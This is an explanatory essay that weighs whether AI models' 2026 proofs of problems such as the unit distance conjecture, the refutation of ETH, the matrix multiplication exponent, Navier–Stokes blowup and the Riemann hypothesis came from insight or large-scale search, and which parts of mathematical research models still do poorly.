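The edited record of the model's reasoning appears to show why it tried number systems of high degree. The record includes the observation that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, meaning solutions of polynomial equations, but that the degree might be enormous. This is followed by the suggestion that the degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples". According to Arul Shankar, the model moved quickly through a vast array of ideas but became methodical once it reached the important one.

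Noga Alon called the solution "an outstanding achievement", and Gowers said he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Daniel Litt said it was the first result AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Thomas Bloom was also surprised, but less so when he learned that the construction was, with hindsight, a natural though far from trivial generalisation of Erdős's. He thought the solution taught mathematicians something about the problem, but noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

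The simplified proof gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but people soon improved the result. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin raised the exponent to about 1.014. The best known upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that related techniques had solved other important problems within a few days.

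### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n switches can be set so that they satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0.

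In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)). As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, but this fraction shrinks very slowly.

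*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains that Anthropic's method first turns a 3-SAT problem into a sum over a network of K nodes, with an edge between every two nodes. Each edge carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its edges. The task is to multiply the numbers from all the nodes for every possible choice of strings on the edges, then add up the results.

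The two ends of an edge must have the same string for it, and checking this takes a lot of computation. The algorithm replaces the checks on a group of edges with a sum of simpler terms, some of them negative, and evaluates each term in whatever order requires the least. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

Each extra round lets the algorithm handle K² nodes instead of K, which doubles log K, and it also divides the exponent by √2. After six rounds, log K is 64 times as large and the exponent is one eighth of its original size. The exponent therefore shrinks by a factor proportional to the square root of log K, which produces the √log n in the running time.

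Majdoddin, who wrote the paper with Claude models, also tested whether the method was an old one restated. With three nodes, it gives nothing beyond ordinary matrix multiplication. With four, it can calculate the sum in about N^3.93 steps, where N is the number of possible strings on an edge, while two established approaches need at least N^4. The difference is small, but it means the method can't just be a rewording of either approach. This is firmer evidence of novelty than an expert's impression, though it covers only those two approaches.

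Much of the early discussion was about what the refutation meant for other results. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) call the two refutations perhaps the biggest bombshells in their field among the recent AI results. They show that researchers can save many of the theorems that relied on the hypothesis by assuming a weaker one. The weaker hypothesis rules out running times such as 2 to the power of n^0.99, and the new algorithms do not refute it.

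The algorithms are also useless in practice, but this matters little for originality, because an impractical algorithm can still contain a new idea. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two versions just tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. For one type of input, Majdoddin reduced the size at which Anthropic's algorithm starts to help from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

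Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof he received from OpenAI completely unreadable.

An idea can be deep even if people simplify it in two days, since people also simplify deep human proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a landmark result about checking proofs by reading only a few randomly chosen places. Irit Dinur later found a quite different proof, which is better known. Finding a shorter proof is much easier once somebody has proved the theorem.

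### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The school method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger grid takes about n^2.81 steps, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. Researchers have tried to lower the exponent since then. In August 2026 Google DeepMind brought it down to 2.37117, less than 0.005 below the 1990 figure.

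In October OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, and in November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the October result alongside the Unique Games Conjecture and others from the same release. Fortnow wrote there that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

The second proof is more surprising. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, explains why in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). He had expected that either somebody would improve on 2.25, or nobody would for a while and he would begin to suspect that it was optimal. It "never occurred" to him that anyone would prove it optimal. He compares this with trisecting an angle using a ruler and compass, which people believed to be impossible long before they had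 any idea how to prove it.

You can look for a faster algorithm by proposing one and testing it, but proving that none exists means ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has imagined. So a model cannot prove optimality just by trying many algorithms, although it could still try many approaches to the proof.

In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026), Fortnow wrote that he still believed P versus NP needed new techniques that AI would not come up with on its own. By the end of the month, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. P versus NP is still open, so Fortnow may be right, but models can now prove limits on computation that researchers had long been unable to prove.

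However, Gasarch was surprised by the theorem and did not discuss the ideas behind the proof. An unexpected theorem can still be proved with familiar methods, as the unit distance result shows. Specialists will have to trace the main steps of the matrix multiplication proof before anyone can say how original they are.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The October release also contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but still far beyond anything proved before. The full hypothesis implies that the error in the predicted number of primes up to x is not much larger than √x. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the error is at most about x^θ for some fixed θ less than 1, such as 0.99.

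The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that the proof stunned leading mathematicians. Alex Kontorovich gave these results the highest praise of any named expert, saying of one proof in the release, apparently this one, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". But people win Fields Medals for important results as well as for new methods, so we can't judge from his remark how original the proof was. About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies the weaker one.

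### The cap-set standard

In August 2026 Gowers said he would be convinced that models had overcome their remaining weakness if they found a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. He said that solution was so surprising because it far surpassed the best earlier bounds, used a method utterly unlike anything he had thought of trying, and led to a flurry of work as people found out what else the method could do.

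Before 2016, the best upper bound on the size of a cap set in n dimensions was slightly below 3ⁿ/n. The main tool was Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves. Ellenberg and Gijswijt reduced the bound to about 2.756ⁿ with a short argument about polynomials. In 1,000 dimensions, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁴.

Gowers adds that the methods should seem beautiful and natural with hindsight, and should be hard to stumble on by accident. He does not require every part to be new. The cap-set solution would fail that test itself, because the key idea came from Croot, Lev and Pach. He wrote this three months after the unit distance result, so he evidently did not think that it met the standard. This is how the four most prominent results compare with his three reasons:

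| Result | Far better than earlier bounds? | Method surprised experts? | Others built on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Yes in principle, though the first improvement was tiny | Partly, but several found it natural with hindsight | Yes, within days |
| 3-SAT | Yes in theory, but not for inputs of any realistic size | Not yet clear | Yes, including simpler proofs within days |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes, and it is optimal | Gasarch was surprised that a proof of optimality existed | Yes, the faster method now works in every number system |
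| Quasi-Riemann | Yes | Kontorovich praised the achievement, not the method | Not yet clear |

The matrix multiplication result comes closest to meeting Gowers's standard. It clearly has the first feature of the cap-set solution, and it seems to be developing the third. Whether it has the second depends on what specialists find in the proof. None of the experts quoted above has compared any of these proofs with the cap-set solution, so there is not yet good reason to say a model has met the standard.

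A smaller result fits part of his description quite well. In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, asked GPT-5.4 Pro to solve Erdős problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Castelvecchi reports that specialists had always started by restating the problem in terms of probability. The model left it in its original form, though according to Tao its solution still implicitly connected the numbers with probability. Jared Lichtman, who works on such problems, compared this to finding a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

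Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) adds that the proof takes less than a page and that Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", a reference to the book in which, Erdős used to say, God kept the most elegant proofs. So by April a model had found a method that at least one specialist considered surprising and beautiful, though not yet on a problem as important as cap sets.

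### How much is a small hint worth?

Experts who study a model's solution often conclude that a suitable person could have found it with a small hint. Melanie Matchett Wood argues this about the nine mathematicians who studied a model's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. She believes that if somebody had gathered them a month earlier and asked them to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* reaches a similar conclusion about any expert with the right background.

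But Wood also says there was no particular reason for anyone to assemble such a group. According to Bloom, a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think it worthwhile to explore other number systems, and know enough about infinite sequences of such systems. Asking the group to look for a counterexample would have met the second condition, and choosing its members would have met the last.

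One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had come close. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems whose degree stays bounded. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he called this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The construction could be set up in many ways, and it was hard to keep track of how they would behave. He warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

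To measure the value of a hint, Gowers and members of his Cambridge group proposed defining the difficulty of a proof as roughly 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints an expert needs and t is the time the expert then takes. The 2ᵏ term is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible set of that length.

On this measure, a few short hints can provide a lot of information. If each hint picks one of about 1,000 plausible directions, it contains about 10 bits, so three hints contain about 30 bits, enough to pick one of about a billion combinations. The hint to look for a counterexample picks between only two options, but it contains more than one bit if you expect the conjecture to be true. If you think there is only a 5% chance that the conjecture is false, the hint contains about 4.3 bits.

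Gowers suggested three hints that could help an expert find the unit distance proof: look for a counterexample, generalise the known construction, and try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes involved small. He guessed that the hints were fairly short in total. He thought an expert would have needed considerably more help to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of different distances between points. He said he was "speculating wildly", and nobody has yet measured how much help an expert would need for either proof.

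Researchers could test claims that a model's method is original, and opinions formed in hindsight can't replace such a test. Before a company published a proof, it could give specialists the problem, then one hint at a time, and record how much progress they made after each hint.

Still, the reaction is probably partly true of the results up to August. Litt notes that a few well-known problems turned out to have short, clever solutions, such as Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. He suspects that people overlook such solutions because they start from a wrong belief or don't know the relevant field. A model that works through long lists of problems is well placed to find them. This makes the unit distance proof less exceptional, though some very good human mathematicians have found proofs of the same kind.

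Gowers himself predicted in May that AI would soon solve many problems that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". The proof that 2.25 is optimal looks like a strong candidate, because someone given the hint to try proving it would still have had almost all the work to do.

### Ruling out an earlier source

Even if experts agree that a method is new to them, it could have been in the model's training data. The Next Web predicted that when a model produces a proof as surprising as the cap-set solution, people will argue about whether the method was there "all along". Such a dispute could be hard to settle because outsiders can't inspect the data.

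The unit distance proof shows how hard it is to give credit properly. OpenAI's paper did not cite some closely related earlier work. Wood notes that if a human author had left this work out, readers would have assumed the author didn't know about it and had found the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that has trained on much of the literature. Victor Wang says the record of the model's reasoning probably shows it using the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on infinite sequences of number systems.

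This problem makes the comparison with people somewhat unfair. Experts count a model's idea as borrowed if they find a source for it, and may still suspect that one exists if they don't. Human mathematicians also absorb ideas from talks and papers that they later forget, but we usually assume their ideas are original when we're unsure.

A proof can still be original if one part of it has a known source. The unit distance proof used infinite sequences that were decades old, but the experts who knew them best had not used them to disprove the conjecture. The mathematicians could identify most of the proof's ingredients and say fairly precisely what the model had added. Rajagopal could do the same for the numbers that replaced his geometric series, because he had written the argument the model was extending.

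## Did the largest proofs come from insight or from large-scale search?

The largest proofs probably needed both insight and large-scale search, in different proportions. For Navier–Stokes, people had already proposed promising strategies, and AI systems did an enormous amount of work to reach a proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge chose the starting point but credits Claude with a crucial idea. Outsiders can't see everything the systems tried in either case, so they have to judge from the history of the methods, the finished proofs, the amount of computation and the accounts of the people involved.

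### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

About 10,000 agents found OpenAI's September proof, working autonomously but under the direction of the company's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

Experts already thought a proof was within reach. On 7 September, the day before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that mathematicians now widely expected that a smooth force could make the equations break down. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had just proved this for three simpler models of fluid flow, with a lot of help from AI. They used a variant of a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao thought was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

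The strategy builds the flow in stages. You start with a smooth flow that obeys the equations under some force, then add a small ripple that varies much faster in space. Tao (2026) explains in a shorter post that the existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, until it dominates just before the breakdown. Then you add a finer ripple, and so on. After each addition the flow no longer quite obeys the equations, and a small change in the force corrects this.

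To simplify, suppose stage n adds 1 to the fluid's top speed and 1/2ⁿ to the force. After 100 stages, the speed has risen by 100, but the force has risen by less than 1. The real corrections to the force have to shrink much faster than this because the force must also stay smooth.

Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI knew which approach looked promising, so the agents had less of the method to find. Even if he is wrong, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy was already public, and the agents could consult a stored copy of the internet. The September proof is therefore strong evidence that agents can complete an extremely difficult argument, but weak evidence that they can think of the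 strategy themselves.

Anyone looking for insight in the proof also has to decide which version to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean proof and found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the ideas in the 166-page written proof may not be the ones Lean checked.

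### The November proof without a force

An outside force makes the problem easier because if a proposed flow doesn't quite satisfy the equations, you can count the mismatch as part of the force, as long as the mismatch is smooth. Without a force, the flow has to satisfy the equations exactly.

Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof for this harder case on 20 November, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the proof starts from a numerical approximation to a flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning that it repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. Suppose the pattern halves in size and doubles in speed with each cycle. In the Navier–Stokes equations, each cycle then takes a quarter as long as the one before. If the first cycle takes one second, all of them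 together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit as that moment approaches.

The proof then has to show that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. A much simpler argument of this kind shows that 2 has a square root near 1.414. The square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more, so some number between them has a square of exactly 2. For a fluid, the error can grow in infinitely many ways, and the proof has to control all of them.

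Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result. As with the forced version, people had identified a plausible strategy before anyone could carry it out. Both proofs therefore fit Gowers's description of models that succeed with known methods. But the search wasn't blind, because mathematicians' strategies had already ruled out much of what it would otherwise have had to cover.

### Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof

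The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the primes and takes complex numbers as inputs. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

Alpöge released his proof with a four-page note about how he and Claude had found it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. By then Alpöge had been doing mathematics with Claude for some months. He had also been preparing for the problem since he was a student, by learning any tools he thought might one day be useful.

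Mowshowitz begins the timeline with OpenAI's October release, which proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues explain that the proof rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. But Alpöge says he noticed a different argument in the release, though it proved less. He recognised it as a version of Stepanov's method with one feature missing.

Stepanov's method proves a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about the number of points on a curve over a finite number system. It relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root is counted. The polynomial (x − 1)³ equals zero only at x = 1, but mathematicians count that root three times. Counted this way, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots. If it has a root of multiplicity 10 at every point you want to count, there can be at most 10 points. For a given degree, higher multiplicity gives a better bound.

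Doing the same with primes is hard. A polynomial has a repeated root wherever it and its derivative both equal zero, but a whole number has no derivative. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift in the chain takes the place of extra multiplicity.

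For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about 1,000. Alpöge thought this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but also wondered what else the length could have been. The key to the unit distance proof was also to let something grow without limit, in that case the degree of the number systems. Maier reads Alpöge as crediting Claude with the whole idea of using theta lifts, but the passage Mowshowitz quotes credits Claude only with the length of the chain.

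Alpöge says he had Claude work with him to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and guided it to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then took over much of the work. Some of it involved automorphic forms that Alpöge says he doesn't know well, so he could hardly have supplied those steps himself. This is probably the best evidence that Claude contributed more than routine calculation.

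The note is still only one participant's account, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. He doesn't explain how Claude arrived at √X. Claude may have worked out why a chain of that length was needed, or it may have tried several lengths until one succeeded.

### How the argument works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes, followed by two steps of a kind mathematicians understand well.

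The simplest of these sums uses the prime powers up to some number y. Each power n of a prime p contributes log p × (y/n − 1), and the smooth approximation y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is about 0.577, is subtracted from the total. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and their contributions total about 9.11. The approximation is 7.25, so the difference is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this difference always stays within roughly 0.046√y of log 2π, which is about 1.84.

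The proof shows that weighted combinations of such sums stay below x raised to a power only slightly greater than 1/2. This bound limits them only from above and only for some values of x. It holds throughout intervals from Y to Y^(3/2) (if Y is 10,000, Y^(3/2) is 1,000,000), and the proof provides such intervals for arbitrarily large Y.

The next step uses this bound to exclude zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Each zero adds a wave to the sum, and the wave's height depends on the zero's real part. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave whose height is proportional to x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, x^0.6 is about 60 times as large as x^0.51, and the ratio keeps growing as x increases. The wave goes up as well as down, so it would eventually exceed the upper bound.

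Other waves could hide it inside a particular interval, so the proof uses the Mellin transform. This converts the sum into a function that becomes infinite at a point corresponding to the zero, so the zero can be detected from the intervals alone. Finally, the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so if there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

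Most of the difficulty is therefore in the first estimate. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of several AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the first estimate and two others. It reduces the first estimate to 13 statements in classical terms but doesn't prove it. The Lean proof is complete, but a readable version would need arguments for all 13.

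### What experts think is new

In late November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof, so experts' opinions about its originality are first impressions. Tao thought it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. These descriptions suggest that the proof combines many known tools.

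Other experts also expect the proof to contain new ideas. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint statement that certified the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain "the new ideas in this proof". Torres adds that the mathematicians Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed what these ideas could make possible in number theory. The most likely new idea so far is the use of ever-longer chains of theta lifts, though specialists will have to check whether anyone has tried something similar before.

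Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics. He also reports that Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Alpöge and Claude may have found such a connection. In October, about five weeks before the proof, Tao said on a podcast that solving the problem would take something beyond current AI.

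### Checking 17 million lines

The published proof consists of 175,187 Lean files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, they contain 17,374,215 lines, an average of about 99 per file. Maier reports around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge also had a written version of more than 250,000 pages but decided not to publish it.

Nobody has to read all this to know that the theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities needed about a day to check four things:

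- Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained a correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined long before.
- All the files compile.
- The theorem at the end matches the library's statement exactly. Two independent programs compared them.
- Lean's kernel and several independent proof checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

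The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

### What a proof's length shows

A proof of 17 million lines didn't necessarily come from brute force, because a proof found through insight can be almost as long when written in Lean. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and mathematicians regard it as one of the great insights of the twentieth century. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents translated it into about 13 million lines of Lean in September 2026.

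Formal proofs can become this long because they have to include everything they use. Alpöge's files depend directly only on Mathlib, so they must also prove any published theorem the argument relies on that Mathlib lacks. Models can also be wordy. The first theorem in Alpöge's unpublished written version opened with the statement that a number other than 1/2 must be more or less than 1/2. Buckmaster and Alpöge had the same trouble with their September fluid proofs. They called the original version "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics" and spent weeks rewriting it.

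On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter Lean version of the Riemann proof. Rubinstein reports that the readable edition has about 300,000 lines and the compact edition about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original's 17 million. It proves the same five theorems from the same axioms, and six checkers accepted it the next day. Most of the original was therefore unnecessary. The compact edition is only about five times as long as the Lean version of the unit distance proof, although that version assumes two published results.

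A proof's length is also a poor measure of how much searching led to it. A counterexample found by testing a billion objects can fit on one line, while a mathematician who sees the right approach immediately may need hundreds of pages for the details. People have also produced proofs too long for anyone to master. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages.

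A long proof can be evidence against blind search. If 100 steps each require a real choice between two options, there are about 10³⁰ possible paths, far too many to try. So a solver that finds a long proof either chose well at many steps or faced mostly routine ones. Many steps in the Riemann proof were obviously routine, but nobody has yet counted how many were not.

### The comparison with Deep Blue

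In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining far more moves than he could. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", which seems to be a remark about machines overtaking people. Zador makes the stronger claim that Claude's approach to the Riemann proof looks like Deep Blue's brute force.

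Zador, a neuroscientist who says he is not a mathematician, supports his claim with a map of five Lean proofs, whose steps he sorted into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof or any of the three proofs found by people, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

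The file structure also suggests that the proof is broad. It has 175,187 files, but the longest chain of imports contains only 203. However, automatically sorting steps into fields is unreliable. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* uses a similar method, whose results agree with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time.

Even if the map is accurate, it shows breadth of knowledge, not brute force. Deep Blue searched by examining huge numbers of moves it never played. The equivalent for Claude would be its failed approaches, which a map of the finished proof leaves out. A person who combined 12 fields would probably get credit for unusual insight.

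### What the amount of computation shows

Leech and colleagues report that each result in OpenAI's October release took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. They estimate, very roughly, that this is 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many as the estimate for one October result. Even if the model had used 20 million tokens on each of the roughly 4,000 October problems, including those it failed to solve, the total would have been about 80 billion.

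OpenAI says the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed much more computation.

A small token budget limits blind search. If exploring one approach takes 20,000 tokens, which is a guess, then 20 million tokens cover 1,000 approaches. With 10 options at each step, that reaches a depth of only three steps. The model solved about one problem in 11, and counting the failures as extra attempts adds roughly one more step. If an approach took only 2,000 tokens, the search would reach just one step further. So unless most of the October proofs had only four or five non-routine steps, the model must have chosen its approaches fairly well.

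A large budget makes brute force possible but doesn't show that the agents used it. On average, each Navier–Stokes agent produced about 13 million tokens, roughly what the model may have used for a single October result. The agents might have tried 10,000 different approaches, or they might have agreed on one and divided it into thousands of lemmas. They sent an average of 270 messages each, so they at least shared a lot of information. Readers can't tell which description is closer unless OpenAI publishes a breakdown of what the agents worked on.

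| Result | Starting strategy | Human guidance | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | A related strategy was already public, and its source is in dispute | OpenAI mathematicians directed the agents | 10,000 agents, 88 hours, about 130 billion tokens |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | One of the expected paths | Two mathematicians worked with AI | Heavy use of AI |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge's combination of two ideas | One expert guided Claude repeatedly | About six weeks on Alpöge's timeline |
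| Typical October result | Chosen by the model | Usually one prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro use |

### How much did human guidance matter?

Good guidance can save a huge amount of computation by pruning the search early. Alpöge may have done this when he chose which ideas to combine. He also saw the potential of an argument that OpenAI's model had found, although OpenAI's release contained a stronger result. Gowers had doubted in May whether models could judge which observations are interesting, and in this case a person made that judgement.

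Anthropic describes an earlier attempt, in August, in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but accidentally found a related result. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then worked out how the findings related to earlier research. By comparison, the attempt that succeeded in November had Alpöge's guidance.

Factors other than guidance could explain the difference. Tao says Alpöge used an internal model, which may have been better than the one from August. The later attempt also had OpenAI's October argument as a starting point, which the earlier one lacked. Given that argument, the internal model might have found the proof without Alpöge's advice.

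Models don't always need expert guidance. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Someone still had to choose the problems, but in most cases nobody seems to have told the model how to approach them.

Anthropic could measure what Alpöge contributed by rerunning the same model without access to the finished proof. It could give one group of agents only the statement of the hypothesis, another group OpenAI's argument as well, and a third group Alpöge's suggestion for extending it. If only the third group made progress, his choice of direction was probably essential. If the first group also succeeded, that would show the model can find the direction itself.

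## At which parts of mathematical research do models still fall short of experts?

Alpöge chose the direction for the Riemann proof, and a list of solved problems doesn't show how well a model can choose a direction by itself. It is also poor evidence of whether models can build theories, explain proofs or avoid mistakes. Mathematicians who used models regularly in 2026 reported weaknesses in all four areas, though some shrank within months.

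### One mathematician's notes, a year apart

Aaron Pixton, whose research includes algebraic geometry, wrote in *Large Language Models in Math* that models helped him mainly where he could easily check their output (Pixton, 2025). He updated this assessment a year later in notes with the same title (Pixton, 2026).

| Task | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to test examples | Saves a lot of time | Handles follow-up requests well, and needs no more checking than his own code |
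| Finding relevant papers | Fairly good | A good starting point, but far from infallible |
| Explaining papers | Unhelpful | Still poor |
| Spotting errors | Only typing and grammar mistakes | Good at checking his own statements |
| Proving things | Not close to being useful | Rarely useful, with an occasional good observation |

The biggest improvement was in what Pixton calls sanity checking. When he doesn't fully understand a statement, he asks a model whether there is a simple counterexample or a standard proof. A serious reply can take up to three hours, so he usually asks before a break. He can quickly tell whether the model has noticed something simple. Writing the question out carefully often clears up his confusion before the model answers.

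Even so, Pixton estimated that models sped up his research by no more than about 15%. He had never spent much time on coding or searching for papers. If someone spends a tenth of their time on such tasks and a model does them all instantly, they finish only about 11% faster. His main bottleneck was his own understanding, which still came mostly from thinking about a problem or discussing it with other mathematicians.

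His complaints about proofs changed too. In 2025 he wrote that models used only very standard techniques and never seemed to find ideas suited to a specific problem. He no longer says this, and two of his favourite results by models are the unit distance disproof and the complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. In 2026 he objects instead that models rarely succeed on problems that people have good reason to think are hard.

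### What a single prompt can do

By contrast, Leslie Ann Goldberg, a theoretical computer scientist at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she didn't believe models could solve major problems until she saw it for herself at the end of July. By 23 September, she reports, a model given a single prompt could solve some difficult problems, including some she had tried and failed to solve. The prompt is an instruction to solve the problem, keep trying, check the work, build a Lean proof and write a paper.

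The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Goldberg was writing about a month later and her prompt asks for something definite, while many of Pixton's problems are open-ended, such as finding "a good formula for X". For example, 1 + 2 + ... + n is a correct formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, but n(n + 1)/2 is a much better one. Unlike proving that the two are equal, finding a good formula requires deciding what counts as good, and Pixton reports that models have some trouble with this.

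Goldberg's prompt also includes the words "perhaps building on Y and Z", so the user may suggest earlier work to start from. An expert who chooses Y and Z well has already done part of the search. Goldberg accepts that this approach can't solve every problem, but neither she nor Pixton counted successes and failures.

Daniel Litt's experience suggests why both could be right. In March 2025 he bet, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 models would still be unable to write, without human help, number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he conceded in August 2026 because he expected models to succeed very soon. He had assumed that a model able to write one such paper could write any of them, but he found that the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He thinks they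 still lack many human skills but can make up for this with superhuman ones, such as breadth of knowledge.

That was two months before OpenAI released results from across mathematics, so the sliver is probably wider now, though it still doesn't cover everything. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) calls AI's performance "extremely jagged", even within mathematics, and notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved despite massive spending on computation. OpenAI's model had no result on most of its October problems, and the systems in Epoch AI's test solved almost none of the Erdős problems.

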